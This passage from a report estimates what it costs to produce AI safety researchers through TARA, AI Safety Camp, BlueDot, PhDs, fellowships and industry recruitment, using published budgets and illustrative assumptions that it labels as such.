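The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a volunteer-run program in Australia, tried to measure that benefit. It taught parts of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, 19 of the 21 participants finished, and on average they gave themselves a 42% chance of completing the curriculum on their own. If they were right, TARA was responsible for about 11 of the 19 completions.

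The program cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. That is about US$580 at roughly 64 US cents to the Australian dollar, around a twentieth of ARENA's cost. Each of the 11 additional completions cost about A$1,700. One more participant would have cost only A$382, because most of the spending was fixed.

TARA cost little because the organizers worked for free, two hosts lent rooms, and participants slept at home. It also skipped reinforcement learning to save time. If the volunteers worked 400 hours, which is a guess, paying them A$50 an hour would have doubled the cost per participant to about A$1,850. The organizers expect later cohorts to cost more for this reason.

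By the time of TARA's report, one participant had an offer from a research program and three had part-time safety roles. TARA's cost works out to A$4,700 for each of these four, but none had yet become a full-time researcher through TARA, and the one entering a research program will cost someone else much more.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp gives people a first project instead of a course. Participants work online in small teams for about three months on a problem proposed by a research lead. The camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the ninth camp, in early 2024, had 159 participants and two staff. The organizers were running out of savings at the time. In an appeal for donations, the camp said it created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

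That range comes from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned. The camp also lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations at the camp. Arb assumed 100 participants a year, a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, and that 5% to 10% of participants would become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have joined the field. Combining the low and high values gives costs of $6,000, $12,000, $30,000 and $60,000 per additional researcher, and the camp publicized the middle two.

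To get the 5% to 10%, Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp, or 7.9% of the 101. Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If none of those who didn't reply had changed careers because of the camp, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

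Using all of these rates gives a much wider range of costs per new researcher:

| Yearly budget | 1.6% (survey, worst case) | 5% | 10% | 20.8% (all 21 new authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $37,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,900 |
| $300,000 | $187,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $14,400 |

Within Arb's preferred conversion rates of 5% to 10%, the budget affects the range more than the conversion rate does, because the budget varies by a factor of five and the conversion rate only by two. But the budget isn't very uncertain, since a funder can ask what the camp plans to spend. Most of the difference depends on whether the camp pays participants. In the eleventh camp's plans, for example, stipends account for the $230,000 between a $70,000 budget and a $300,000 one. Nobody knows the conversion rate, and over the whole table it matters more than the budget. Arb put a 70% probability on the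 true rate being between 5% and 10%, which leaves a 30% chance that it falls outside that range.

A "new researcher" in Arb's count is also not necessarily productive. The person has published something on AI or AI safety, but may not have a job in the field or be doing work that others use. Arb did not assess the quality of the research.

Sam Holton, one of Arb's authors, later checked the estimate against the Center for AI Safety's model. He assumed that each new researcher provides ten quality-adjusted research years at a cost of $30,000, or 333 such years per $1 million. He found this similar to the Center's estimate for one of its own courses. The agreement depends heavily on the assumption of ten years. With 2.98 productive years per researcher, as in the invented program, $1 million buys about 99.

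#### Is the camp 50 times cheaper than MATS?

A participant in the 2021–22 camp, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, called the camp "incredibly cheap" and guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. Another reader multiplied the camp's cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher by 50, got $600,000 to $1.5 million for a MATS researcher, and asked whether the claim still seemed right. An organizer replied that the claim was presumably about the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 for the camp.

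The claim holds per participant, since MATS's average of $59,000 is 20 to 98 times the camp's cost. The gap per researcher is much smaller because MATS places a far larger share of its participants. Its $74,000 per placement is 2.5 to 6 times the $12,000 to $30,000 that the camp advertised. That comparison favors MATS, because the $74,000 counts people who would have joined the field anyway, whom Arb tried to exclude from the camp's figure. If half of MATS's placements would not have joined otherwise (an invented share), MATS costs 5 to 12 times as much as the camp per added researcher. But if the camp's true conversion rate is 1.6% and it pays stipends, it costs more than MATS even after that correction.

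These ratios also count someone with one publication the same as someone with a safety job. The commenter found MATS more useful than the camp, which he attributed to MATS being full-time and in person.

#### The camp since 2024

The camp survived and ran its tenth edition in early 2025. It received 405 applications for that edition and had raised about $103,000 for it by the time it sought money for the eleventh, according to its appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. With around 150 participants, that is about $690 each. AI Safety Camp (2025) scheduled the eleventh edition for January to April 2026. The camp said that $40,000 in donations and $21,000 in savings would pay two organizers and support 25 projects, or about $2,400 per project. Raising $300,000 instead would support 40 projects and pay stipends of $1,000 to $1,500, at a cost of about $8,000 per project including the savings.

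Low pay explains much of the low cost. Under the $40,000 plan, each organizer would earn $30,500. If each earned $100,000, the same 25 projects would cost $200,000, more than three times as much. The camp has nearly closed more than once, which suggests that donors can't count on people working at the lower rate forever.

The camp says its alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations over seven years. Nobody has adjusted these figures for people who would have found such work anyway, and not all the jobs are in research. The camp supports campaigns to slow or stop AI development alongside technical projects, and its eleventh edition included a plan for a YouTube channel. The organizers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, so they would not count every placement as a success.

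Donors disagree about how good the camp is. Austin Chen, who made a small donation through Manifund, asked why others weren't more enthusiastic and whether the camp's quality had fallen. Linda Linsefors, an organizer, replied that funding had become scarcer across AI safety. Another supporter, Jay Bailey, considered the camp the most effective way he knew to turn money into safety talent, but said his view was "largely based on vibes". Other opinions of the camp also seem to rest on little evidence.

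### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact's courses reach many more people, at an even earlier stage. BlueDot now says that over 10,000 people have taken them, up from the 7,000 that 80,000 Hours counted. It has raised $71 million, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and it plans to grow from 20 staff to 50. Much of the money is therefore for people it hasn't yet taught, so the total can't be used to work out what its past students' careers cost.

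An older grant allows a better estimate. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* lists about $4.98 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* reports that a change in February 2025 roughly halved the grant to $2.47 million. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024. If one year's share of the grant covered all its costs that year, it spent between $350 and $710 per person. Any spending funded by other donors would raise this figure.

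80,000 Hours assumes nearly 100 additional careers among 7,000 people, or about 1.4%, which means each additional career cost $25,000 to $50,000. If the 10% instead means 10 percentage points, the cost falls to between $3,500 and $7,100. The 10% was only an illustration, and 80,000 Hours notes in a footnote that some alumni will take safety jobs later, that some will leave, and that facilitators outside BlueDot's staff deserve part of the credit.

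If half of these careers are in research, the cost per additional researcher is twice as high, or $50,000 to $100,000 under the more modest assumption.

The count of nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni with full-time safety jobs is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate that the whole field had just over a thousand full-time people in 2025. Together, the two figures would make BlueDot's alumni most of the field. More likely, the field is larger than that, the two counts define a safety job differently, or many people took a course after they had joined the field. People in the last group may have learned something useful, but BlueDot didn't bring them into the field.

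BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects, or $126,000 for each of the 100 additional careers. That is several times the cost of the courses. The comparison is unfair to BlueDot because many of the grants may lead to careers that nobody has counted yet, but future estimates of the program's cost will have to include the grants.

### Comparing early and late stages

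These programs often train the same people, which is a problem for ranking them by cost per researcher and funding the cheapest. ARENA (2025) lists MATS, LASR and Pivotal among the places its alumni have gone. TARA aims to prepare people for MATS and LASR, and one participant described AI Safety Camp as a way into MATS and ARENA. People also move in the other direction. ARENA's eighth course included some who had recently finished another safety program.

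Suppose 15 people go through ARENA, five of them then get into MATS, and four of those five end up in safety research. The other ten find other work. (The one-in-three share going on to MATS is invented.) ARENA has spent $184,500, or about $46,000 for each of the four researchers, and MATS has spent $295,000, or about $74,000 each. The four researchers went through both programs, so each cost about $120,000 in total, and ARENA's lower figure doesn't make it a cheaper way to produce them.

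If a funder believed the ranking and moved money from MATS to ARENA, MATS would have fewer places, and the share of ARENA's participants who get in might fall by half. ARENA's cost per researcher would then double to about $92,000, even though its teaching was as good as before. The two stages are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Arb made the same point when it compared the camp with grants for individual study, which averaged $53,000 a year. It found the camp cheaper or about the same, but warned that the two serve people at different stages.

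The value of expanding a stage depends on whether places or qualified applicants are scarce. If MATS is turning away people as good as those it admits, another ARENA graduate will mostly take a place from someone else, while another place at MATS adds nearly one researcher. If MATS can't find enough qualified applicants, another ARENA graduate adds nearly one researcher, while another place at MATS adds little. The 571 applications for ARENA's eighth course suggest that places are scarce, at least at that stage. However, 80,000 Hours reports that safety jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what employers want, so a large number of applications doesn't prove that many of the applicants are good.

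Two programs can both fairly claim credit for the same result. Apollo Research's chief executive credits MATS with the organization's existence, and AI Safety Camp counts two of Apollo's founders among its alumni. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked at Apollo, says that without the sixth camp he would probably have entered the field at least a year later, and might not have entered at all. His camp project continued for two more years, first on grants from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo. The camp's few thousand dollars may have been essential to his career, but they were a small part of the cost of his becoming a researcher.

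Early programs can also save money for later ones. Someone who discovers on a $600 course that they dislike the work won't take up a $59,000 fellowship place. If better-prepared applicants raised the share of MATS fellows who find safety work from 70% to 80%, the cost per placement would fall from $84,000 to $74,000. The saving would appear in MATS's figures, and the course would get no credit for the person who dropped out.

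Ranking programs by cost makes sense when they do the same job for similar people. ARENA and TARA can reasonably compare their spending per person who finishes a given part of the curriculum, as long as they allow for the contacts participants make in London. But to compare a short course with a PhD or an experienced hire, a funder needs the cost of the whole route, which in the example was $120,000 per placed researcher rather than $46,000.

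## What does a researcher trained through a PhD cost?

A doctoral student in machine learning costs about $315,000 over five years in the United States and about $181,000 over four years in the United Kingdom, far more per person than a fellowship or a course. But a PhD student also does years of research, so the cost per researcher depends heavily on what that research is worth.

### What a place costs

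Most of the cost of a PhD is the stipend and tuition. The main US government fellowship, described in the National Science Foundation's *Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*, currently pays each student $37,000 a year and the university $16,000 a year in place of tuition and fees. These payments last three years and total $159,000 per student, who needs other support for the rest of the degree.

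The $53,000 a year is less than the full cost because the university has to absorb any tuition above $16,000 and NSF pays no overhead, the charge universities add to grants for buildings and administration. A supervisor who pays a student from an ordinary research grant often has to cover overhead too. If overhead were 50% of the stipend, for example, it would add $18,500 a year.

Travel and computing cost extra. Open Philanthropy's former AI fellowship allowed $10,000 a year for research support, according to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Adding that to NSF's terms gives a basic US budget:

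| Item | Per year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $37,000 | $185,000 |
| Tuition and fees | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| Travel, computing and other research costs | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $63,000 | $315,000 |

Four years would cost $252,000 and six $378,000. Compute is the item most likely to push spending over this budget. At the $8,000 a month that MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows, a year of compute costs $96,000, more than the table's total for that year. Students can use university clusters, which shifts the cost to the university, or choose questions that need less compute, which narrows the research they can do.

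British students cost less, partly because their degrees are shorter. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for 2026–27 in its *Guidance for training grant holders*. Adding the projected rates for the following three years from the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels* brings a four-year place to about £113,000, or $141,000 at the exchange rate in ERA's grant. The same $10,000 a year for research costs raises the total to $181,000.

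UKRI often pays less than this. It reports that its engineering and physical sciences council spent £225.3 million on 10,895 active students in 2024–25, or about £20,700 each. The minimum stipend and fee that year came to £24,000. Universities, companies and other partners also pay for some of these students, which probably explains the gap. The council's spending per student has risen by 36% since 2015–16. UKRI expects the cost of a doctorate to keep rising, partly because of a government review of what it really costs universities to train a student.

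### Doctoral fellowships for AI safety

Two fellowships have paid for PhDs with AI safety in mind. The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded five classes from 2018 to 2022. It paid a $40,000 stipend, the $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees, up to the fifth year of the PhD. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* give the approximate five-year cost of each class:

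| Class | Fellows | Total | Per fellow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,135,000 | $162,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| All | 40 | $8,600,000 | $215,000 | |

Five full years on these terms would cost $250,000 before tuition, so the average of $215,000 must include many students who were already partway through their PhDs. Only three of the eleven 2022 fellows were about to start a PhD, and one was in his fifth year. The 2022 figure is also low because another funder paid half the cost of five fellows. If $1.84 million is only Open Philanthropy's share, a fully funded fellow that year cost about $216,000.

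The other funder was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 yearly stipend in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund, according to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. It isn't clear whether the research fund is yearly, but Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* mentions it alongside the annual funding, which suggests it may be. With tuition at NSF's $16,000 a year, a fellow would cost $290,000 over five years if the fund is a single payment and $330,000 if it is yearly. Actual tuition could be much higher.

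The Institute names 15 fellows from the classes of 2022 to 2025. It isn't taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and it has given no date for reopening.

Neither funder has published the share of its fellows who went on to do alignment research. The Institute lists some of its fellows' papers and one later job, that of Zhijing Jin (class of 2022), who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Open Philanthropy describes only what its 2022 fellows were working on when they joined. Several were working on alignment, and others studied robustness or the mathematics of how neural networks learn, which may count as alignment research depending on the definition.

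Like the organizers of AI Safety Camp, the Institute does not count every safety job as a success. It considers working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, even on a safety team, bad for humanity on balance. A fellow who takes such a job within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay to charity.

### New places, new topics and top-ups

A doctoral grant can create a place for someone who would not otherwise have done a PhD, move a student who already has funding to an alignment topic, or give more money to a student who was going to work on alignment anyway.

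| What the funder buys | Cost over five years | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A new place | $315,000 | A student |
| A change of topic | $100,000 to $250,000 | Alignment research by an existing student |
| A top-up | $65,000 | More time, compute or travel for a committed student |

Funding an alignment student's PhD does not necessarily produce an additional alignment researcher. If her supervisor would otherwise have paid her from a grant, a fellowship frees that money for somebody else, who may work on something unrelated to alignment. A funder would be more likely to add an alignment researcher by paying for an extra student in an alignment group that has time to supervise one but no money to pay them.

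Moving students from other topics to alignment could add many more researchers. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 4,854 people graduated from US universities with AI-relevant PhDs, according to 2022 data. If 1% of a class that size moved to alignment, the field would gain about 49 people in one year, more than the Open Phil AI Fellowship funded in five years.

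No one seems to have measured what it costs to persuade a PhD student to switch to alignment. The range in the table assumes a grant of $10,000 a year to students who choose alignment topics. If half of the recipients would otherwise have worked on something else, each switch costs $100,000 over five years. If only a fifth would have, each costs $250,000. The Center for AI Safety also uses $250,000, but as the cost of fully funding a student through a PhD. With either kind of funding, the student may drop the topic once the money stops.

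A top-up is the cheapest purchase and the easiest to mistake for one of the others. Raising a student from NSF's terms to Open Philanthropy's would cost $65,000, with $3,000 more in stipend and $10,000 for research each year. The money might free a student from teaching, pay for larger experiments or persuade them not to leave for industry, but it does not bring a new person into the field.

The Buterin fellowship's eligibility rule allows grants for all of these. It accepts students who plan to work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) and existing students who would otherwise lack funding to work on it. The existing students have to show that they need the money, which makes the grant more likely to change what they do.

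### How many finish, and where they go

The standard figures on PhD completion show low completion rates and are very old. The Council of Graduate Schools (2008) found that 23% of US doctoral students finished within five years, 36% within six, and 57% within ten. In computing, only 41% finished within ten years. These students entered between 1992 and 1995, according to UMBC's *PhD Completion and Attrition*, which uses the same data. Many of the computing students would have been partway through their PhDs when the internet boom began, which may have tempted some to leave.

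The sample for computing was also small. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) reports that the data came from 17 programs at 15 institutions, and that departments often can't tell whether a student on leave has left for good.

Completion in computer science is probably much higher now. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its yearly survey of North American departments, follows 63 departments from 2020 to 2025. They awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025. At a 41% completion rate, that many doctorates would require about 3,300 new students a year, almost twice the departments' largest intake in the period (1,714 in 2021). Some students may have finished late because of the pandemic, but a backlog is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

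The same departments had 10,056 students enrolled in 2025. Dividing that number by their intake in 2021 or in 2025 (1,446) gives an estimated typical stay of six to seven years, so five years of funding may not be enough.

Most graduates with jobs go into industry. The Computing Research Association puts the share at 61.7% for US computing doctorates in 2025, with 32.2% in academia. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* gives 66.4% for computer science in 2024. Fortune reports 70% for AI-relevant PhDs in 2023.

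These shares leave out many graduates. The Association doesn't know what 578 of its 2,093 graduates did next, and the Center's 66.4% covers only people with definite jobs, who were 55% of the total. Another 22% had postdoctoral positions, and 21% were still looking. So only about 36% of all computer science graduates had a definite job in industry. The Center's survey is more complete. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (National Academies, 2025) reports that over 90% of doctoral recipients answer it, while about 73% of US institutions answer the Association's.

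Much of the best-known alignment research happens at AI companies, so for most funders a graduate's taking a job in industry is not a loss in itself. The important figure is how many graduates work on alignment there, which none of these surveys measured.

### From a place to an alignment researcher

Suppose a funder creates 100 new US places for students who intend to work on alignment.

| Step | Basis | Result |
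|---|---|---|
| Cost of a five-year place | Published stipend, tuition and research amounts | $315,000 |
| Students who finish | Guess: 70%, well above the old 41% | 70 |
| Cost of each student who leaves | Invented: they leave after two years | $126,000 |
| Total cost | 70 full places and 30 partial ones | $25.8 million |
| Cost per graduate | Total divided by 70 | $369,000 |
| Graduates who do alignment research | Invented: 60% | 42 |
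| Cost per graduate who does alignment research | Total divided by 42 | $615,000 |

If every graduate needed a sixth year of funding, the last figure would be $720,000. If only 41% finished, it would be about $827,000, and if only 30% of graduates did alignment research, it would be $1.23 million. At British prices, with the original shares, it would be about $366,000.

A student who leaves a PhD in the third year to join a safety team still becomes an alignment researcher, and does so earlier than planned. If ten of the 30 students who leave join safety teams, the funder gets 52 researchers for $497,000 each. The completion rate therefore matters less in alignment research than in a field where nobody will hire a researcher without a doctorate.

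MATS looks far cheaper than a PhD. Its average cost per placed researcher was $98,000 if three-quarters of the people it places do research, and $315,000 would pay for about five MATS fellows. But some people do both, so their training costs the sum of the two.

The student also bears a large cost. An engineer who leaves a $180,000 salary for NSF's stipend loses $143,000 a year, or $715,000 over five years, which is more than twice what the funder pays.

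### Research done during the degree

The $615,000 figure counts everything a student does before graduating as training. This overstates the cost of training, because a funder would have been glad to pay for some of that work even if the student had then left the field. In 2023, for example, three Buterin fellows from the class of 2022 published a survey of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgments of their answers.

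One way to allow for this is to subtract the cost of having an already trained researcher do the same work. If each of the 70 students who finish spends three of the five years on alignment research and the other two on courses, teaching and false starts, and the 30 who leave produce nothing, the total is 210 student-years of research. The report's illustrative salary of $200,000 can serve as the cost of a year of a productive researcher's work.

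| Value of a student's year, relative to a productive researcher's | Value of the research | Remaining cost per graduate who does alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $615,000 |
| 0.1 | $4.2 million | $515,000 |
| 0.25 | $10.5 million | $365,000 |
| 0.5 | $21 million | $115,000 |

At about 0.6, the research alone is worth the whole $25.8 million, and the funder gets the trained researchers for nothing.

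The disagreement over whether PhDs are expensive is therefore largely about the first column. In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the Center for AI Safety values an hour of a PhD student's work at a tenth of a research scientist's. It expects the average graduate of a top program to be worth about two-thirds of a scientist. A tenth seems low for the last years of a degree, when a good student may be running projects and supervising younger students, but it could be too high for the first year. The Center describes its assumptions as first-pass guesses. It also values students by their expected careers, so the low value it places on their work during the degree doesn't mean it considers PhDs a waste of money.

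MATS fellows publish too, so a fair comparison also credits MATS for their research. If a third of MATS's spending pays for research, its cost per placed researcher falls from $98,000 to about $65,000. The PhD then costs nearly eight times as much if a student's year is valued at 0.1, but less than twice as much if it is valued at 0.5.

The main argument against the PhD is the time it takes. A student who starts in 2026 may not finish until 2032, which leaves fewer productive years before any fixed date. The methods and models a student begins with could be obsolete by the time they finish the thesis. Someone who could already do useful work at a company or nonprofit may also lose years to course requirements and low compute budgets.

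A PhD may teach people to choose research problems better than a short fellowship does. A doctoral student has to choose problems, abandon some of them and defend the choice to people outside the field. A fellow with three months usually works on a question that a mentor suggested, and has little time to find out that it was a bad one. This difference matters if the field is short of people who can set a research direction. However, neither the fellowships nor the universities have published a comparison of how well their graduates choose problems, and people who get into PhD programs may have been better at it to begin with.

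A PhD also leads to jobs that train other researchers. About 9% of new US computer science PhDs in 2024 had a tenure-track faculty job lined up, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, and more will get one after a postdoc. The median department in the Computing Research Association's survey awards 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor, or four or five in a decade. The Center for AI Safety counts a professor as ten research scientists, which partly offsets the low value it gives to students. But a new professor's students still need funding, which costs $315,000 each on the terms above.

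## What does it cost to recruit experienced people from industry or other sciences?

An experienced engineer or scientist who can start alignment work at once may cost an employer only about $50,000 to recruit. One who first needs six months of retraining costs donors roughly $120,000 to $350,000, depending mainly on how many of the people who retrain find a post. These one-off costs exclude annual pay, which is advertised at about $155,000 to $500,000 for experienced safety researchers.

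Most employers want experienced people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight safety organizations in June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to set their own direction and supervise others. They also found that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools, because juniors often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also wanted people who could lead work independently from the start.

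In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), several of the 38 leaders of AI organizations surveyed thought that one to three years of relevant work plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough experience, except for technical research.

### One-off costs

An employer can pay a recruiter or search for candidates itself. At an assumed fee of 25% of first-year pay, a recruiter would cost $55,000 for a job paying $220,000. MATS's interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they knew who had. Recruiters can find candidates but can't supply that evidence, so senior staff have to do much of the work.

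80,000 Hours' *Recap*, an article about an earlier survey of employers, gives the example of a hire that takes one month of senior staff time, which it values at $100,000. That figure is the value of the work those staff would otherwise have done. At a salary of $285,000 a year, the same month costs about $24,000 in the accounts.

A trial period can cost more than the search. 80,000 Hours says that when Open Philanthropy hired research analysts in 2018, it often couldn't tell who would be a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial, despite a long application process. Two months at $220,000 a year is $37,000 per candidate, or $73,000 per hire if half are hired, though candidates may also do useful work during the trial.

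Finding, choosing and training someone can take over a year, and a bad hire means starting again. While the post is empty, the employer saves the salary, but the research doesn't get done. If a year of that research is worth $100,000 more than the salary, leaving the post empty for nine months costs $75,000, although donors aren't billed for it.

Relocation and retraining have better figures. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a new residency for experienced researchers that offers up to $25,000 for moving. Grants for individual study averaged $53,000 a year in Arb's comparison with AI Safety Camp, so six months would cost $26,500. Six months of compute at $8,000 a month, the amount MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows, would come to $48,000.

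| One-off cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, if used | Assumed 25% of $220,000 | $55,000 |
| Senior staff time | One month's salary at $285,000 a year | $24,000 |
| Empty post | Invented: nine months at a net loss of $100,000 a year | $75,000 of lost research |
| Relocation | MATS's maximum | $25,000 |
| Six months' living costs | Average study grant | $26,500 |
| Six months' compute | MATS's autumn 2026 rate | up to $48,000 |

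Few hires would involve every cost in the table. AI companies can avoid most of these costs by moving their own engineers onto safety work. MATS's interviewees said that companies rely heavily on internal hires to build safety measures into products, since those engineers already know the company's systems.

### Pay at nonprofits, the UK government and AI companies

| Employer | Advertised yearly pay | In US dollars |
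|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, level 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | $156,000 to $168,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, level 7 | £145,000 | $181,000 |
| MATS Residency | $155,000 to $285,000 | same |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000 to $500,000 | same |

The dollar figures use the exchange rate in ERA's grant. The Institute's numbers come from an advert for a Research Scientist on its strategic awareness team. Less than half of the £145,000 is ordinary salary, and the rest is an allowance for technical talent. A pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary adds about £20,000. The post also requires a security clearance, and candidates need at least two years of UK residency to get it, so the Institute can't recruit someone living in California just by offering higher pay.

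Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gives the pay range, probably excluding equity, for a post in San Francisco. An older advert for a similar job, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, gave a range of $280,000 to $600,000.

The middle of Anthropic's range is $205,000 a year above the middle of MATS's. MATS is only one nonprofit and others may pay more, but within a year or two a gap of that size would add up to more than the one-off cost of recruiting most people. The top of MATS's range is $65,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's. The gap is wider for the most sought-after people, since 80,000 Hours says that AI firms can pay employees millions of dollars and that safety organizations can't match them.

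A nonprofit that tries to match a company's offer may have to raise everyone's pay. Suppose it has ten researchers on $220,000 and offers an eleventh $350,000. If the ten insist on the same salary, the new hire adds $1.65 million to the yearly wage bill, of which $1.3 million goes to raises for existing staff. The nonprofit would do better to look for people who care about something else it can offer, such as the freedom to pursue their own research agenda.

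People who would want a safety job regardless of the pay may be fewer than they seem. Jay Bailey, the AI Safety Camp supporter, promised to donate all the extra money he would earn if he took a job on an AI company's safety team. Almost immediately, he noticed that he was much less interested in one such job he was applying for. He had made the promise thinking he didn't need it to keep money from influencing him, though this is only one man's account of his own motives.

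Bidding for researchers who already work on alignment mostly moves them between employers. When someone leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic's alignment team, the number of alignment researchers stays the same. Higher pay helps the field grow only when it brings people in from other work or keeps current researchers from leaving the field.

### Grants, fellowships and the MATS Residency

A career-transition grant pays someone's living costs while they study or try a first project. It is the cheapest of these routes for a donor, at $26,500 for six months, but the recipient may have no supervisor and no job arranged for afterwards. If a quarter of recipients found research posts, the grants would cost $106,000 per person who found one.

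Some programs look for scientists whose expertise might apply to alignment. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, is known for a fellowship that brings in researchers from other sciences. Its *Research Residency 2026* describes a shorter program, run with the research organization Iliad, in which participants work full time with experienced mentors for six weeks on mathematical approaches to alignment. At the average weekly cost of a twelve-week MATS fellowship, six weeks would cost about $30,000 per person.

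That would be cheap for a trained mathematician, but it would not be the whole cost. PIBBSS wants participants to later raise philanthropic money, either to start research groups or to support other projects, so the six weeks are partly a way to find out who is worth a much larger grant.

The MATS Residency is the most expensive of these routes. Kidd proposed it in an appeal for donations as a one-to-two-year program for senior researchers. MATS opened applications on August 25, 2026, will close them on October 31, and plans to begin the first intake in early 2027. It will take up to 30 residents a year for six to 24 months each.

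Pay could cost from $77,500 for six months at the bottom of the pay range to $570,000 for two years at the top. A year at the midpoint costs $220,000. Compute has no preset limit, but at $16,000 a month, the most MATS will give technical fellows in winter 2027, it would cost $192,000 a year. With $25,000 for relocation, one year at midpoint pay would cost $437,000 before benefits, offices and staff.

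How much of this counts as the cost of producing a researcher depends on the track. The Bridge track is for people with a research record in a neighboring field, such as machine learning professors, who need time to build a record in AI safety. It is also open to MATS alumni who temporarily can't join an AI company, though they aren't new to the field. The Anchor track is a two-year research job, so nearly all of its cost is ordinary employment. The Incubation track supports people founding a research agenda or an organization.

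The residency should give funders better evidence than a grant does. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, a panel reviews each resident's work at the end of each research block, typically 12 weeks long. MATS should therefore be able to tell if a resident isn't making progress after about three months, when it has spent $55,000 on their pay, though it doesn't say that it will end anyone's residency early.

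### What employers say a hire is worth

Surveys of employers produce much larger numbers. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. They worked on many causes, not only AI. The survey asked how much money they would need to receive to be indifferent to three outcomes:

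| Outcome | Junior (mean) | Senior (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring their second choice instead of their first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community's not gaining a person like their typical hire | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Rethink Priorities infers from the last row that a project could justify a budget of $2 million if it brings in one such junior person a year who would not otherwise have come. This figure estimates the most a funder should be willing to pay. The survey does not show what the project would actually cost, which could be $50,000 or $5 million.

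*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* shows the difference more directly, because it asked about the value of a program's graduates. Fifty blog readers with experience in alignment compared various goods with one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. Their answers implied a median value of $125,000 per researcher, rounded to $100,000 in the results. A commenter who seems to work at MATS replied that $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort, which puts the cost at $20,000 to $25,000. It is about two and a half times Kidd's later cost figure of $40,800.

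Another commenter objected that the last person admitted is worse than the typical one, and that someone had already paid for the reading and courses that prepared them. Both points narrow the gap between value and cost, but the two are still different quantities.

The employers' numbers are also poor estimates of value. Employers in the 2024 survey had 30 minutes to complete the questionnaire, some said the questions were too difficult, and their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In a 2018 survey, many employers wanted hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to give up a recent hire for three years. 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated those figures. It also pointed out that employers who can easily raise money will ask for a lot of it in exchange for a good employee. Their answers mostly reflect how little they need more money.

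The same article uses invented numbers to explain why small differences between candidates could matter a lot. Three people would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net values would be $50,000, $10,000 and $0. The first person's net value is five times the second's, though the first person's output is worth only 36% more.

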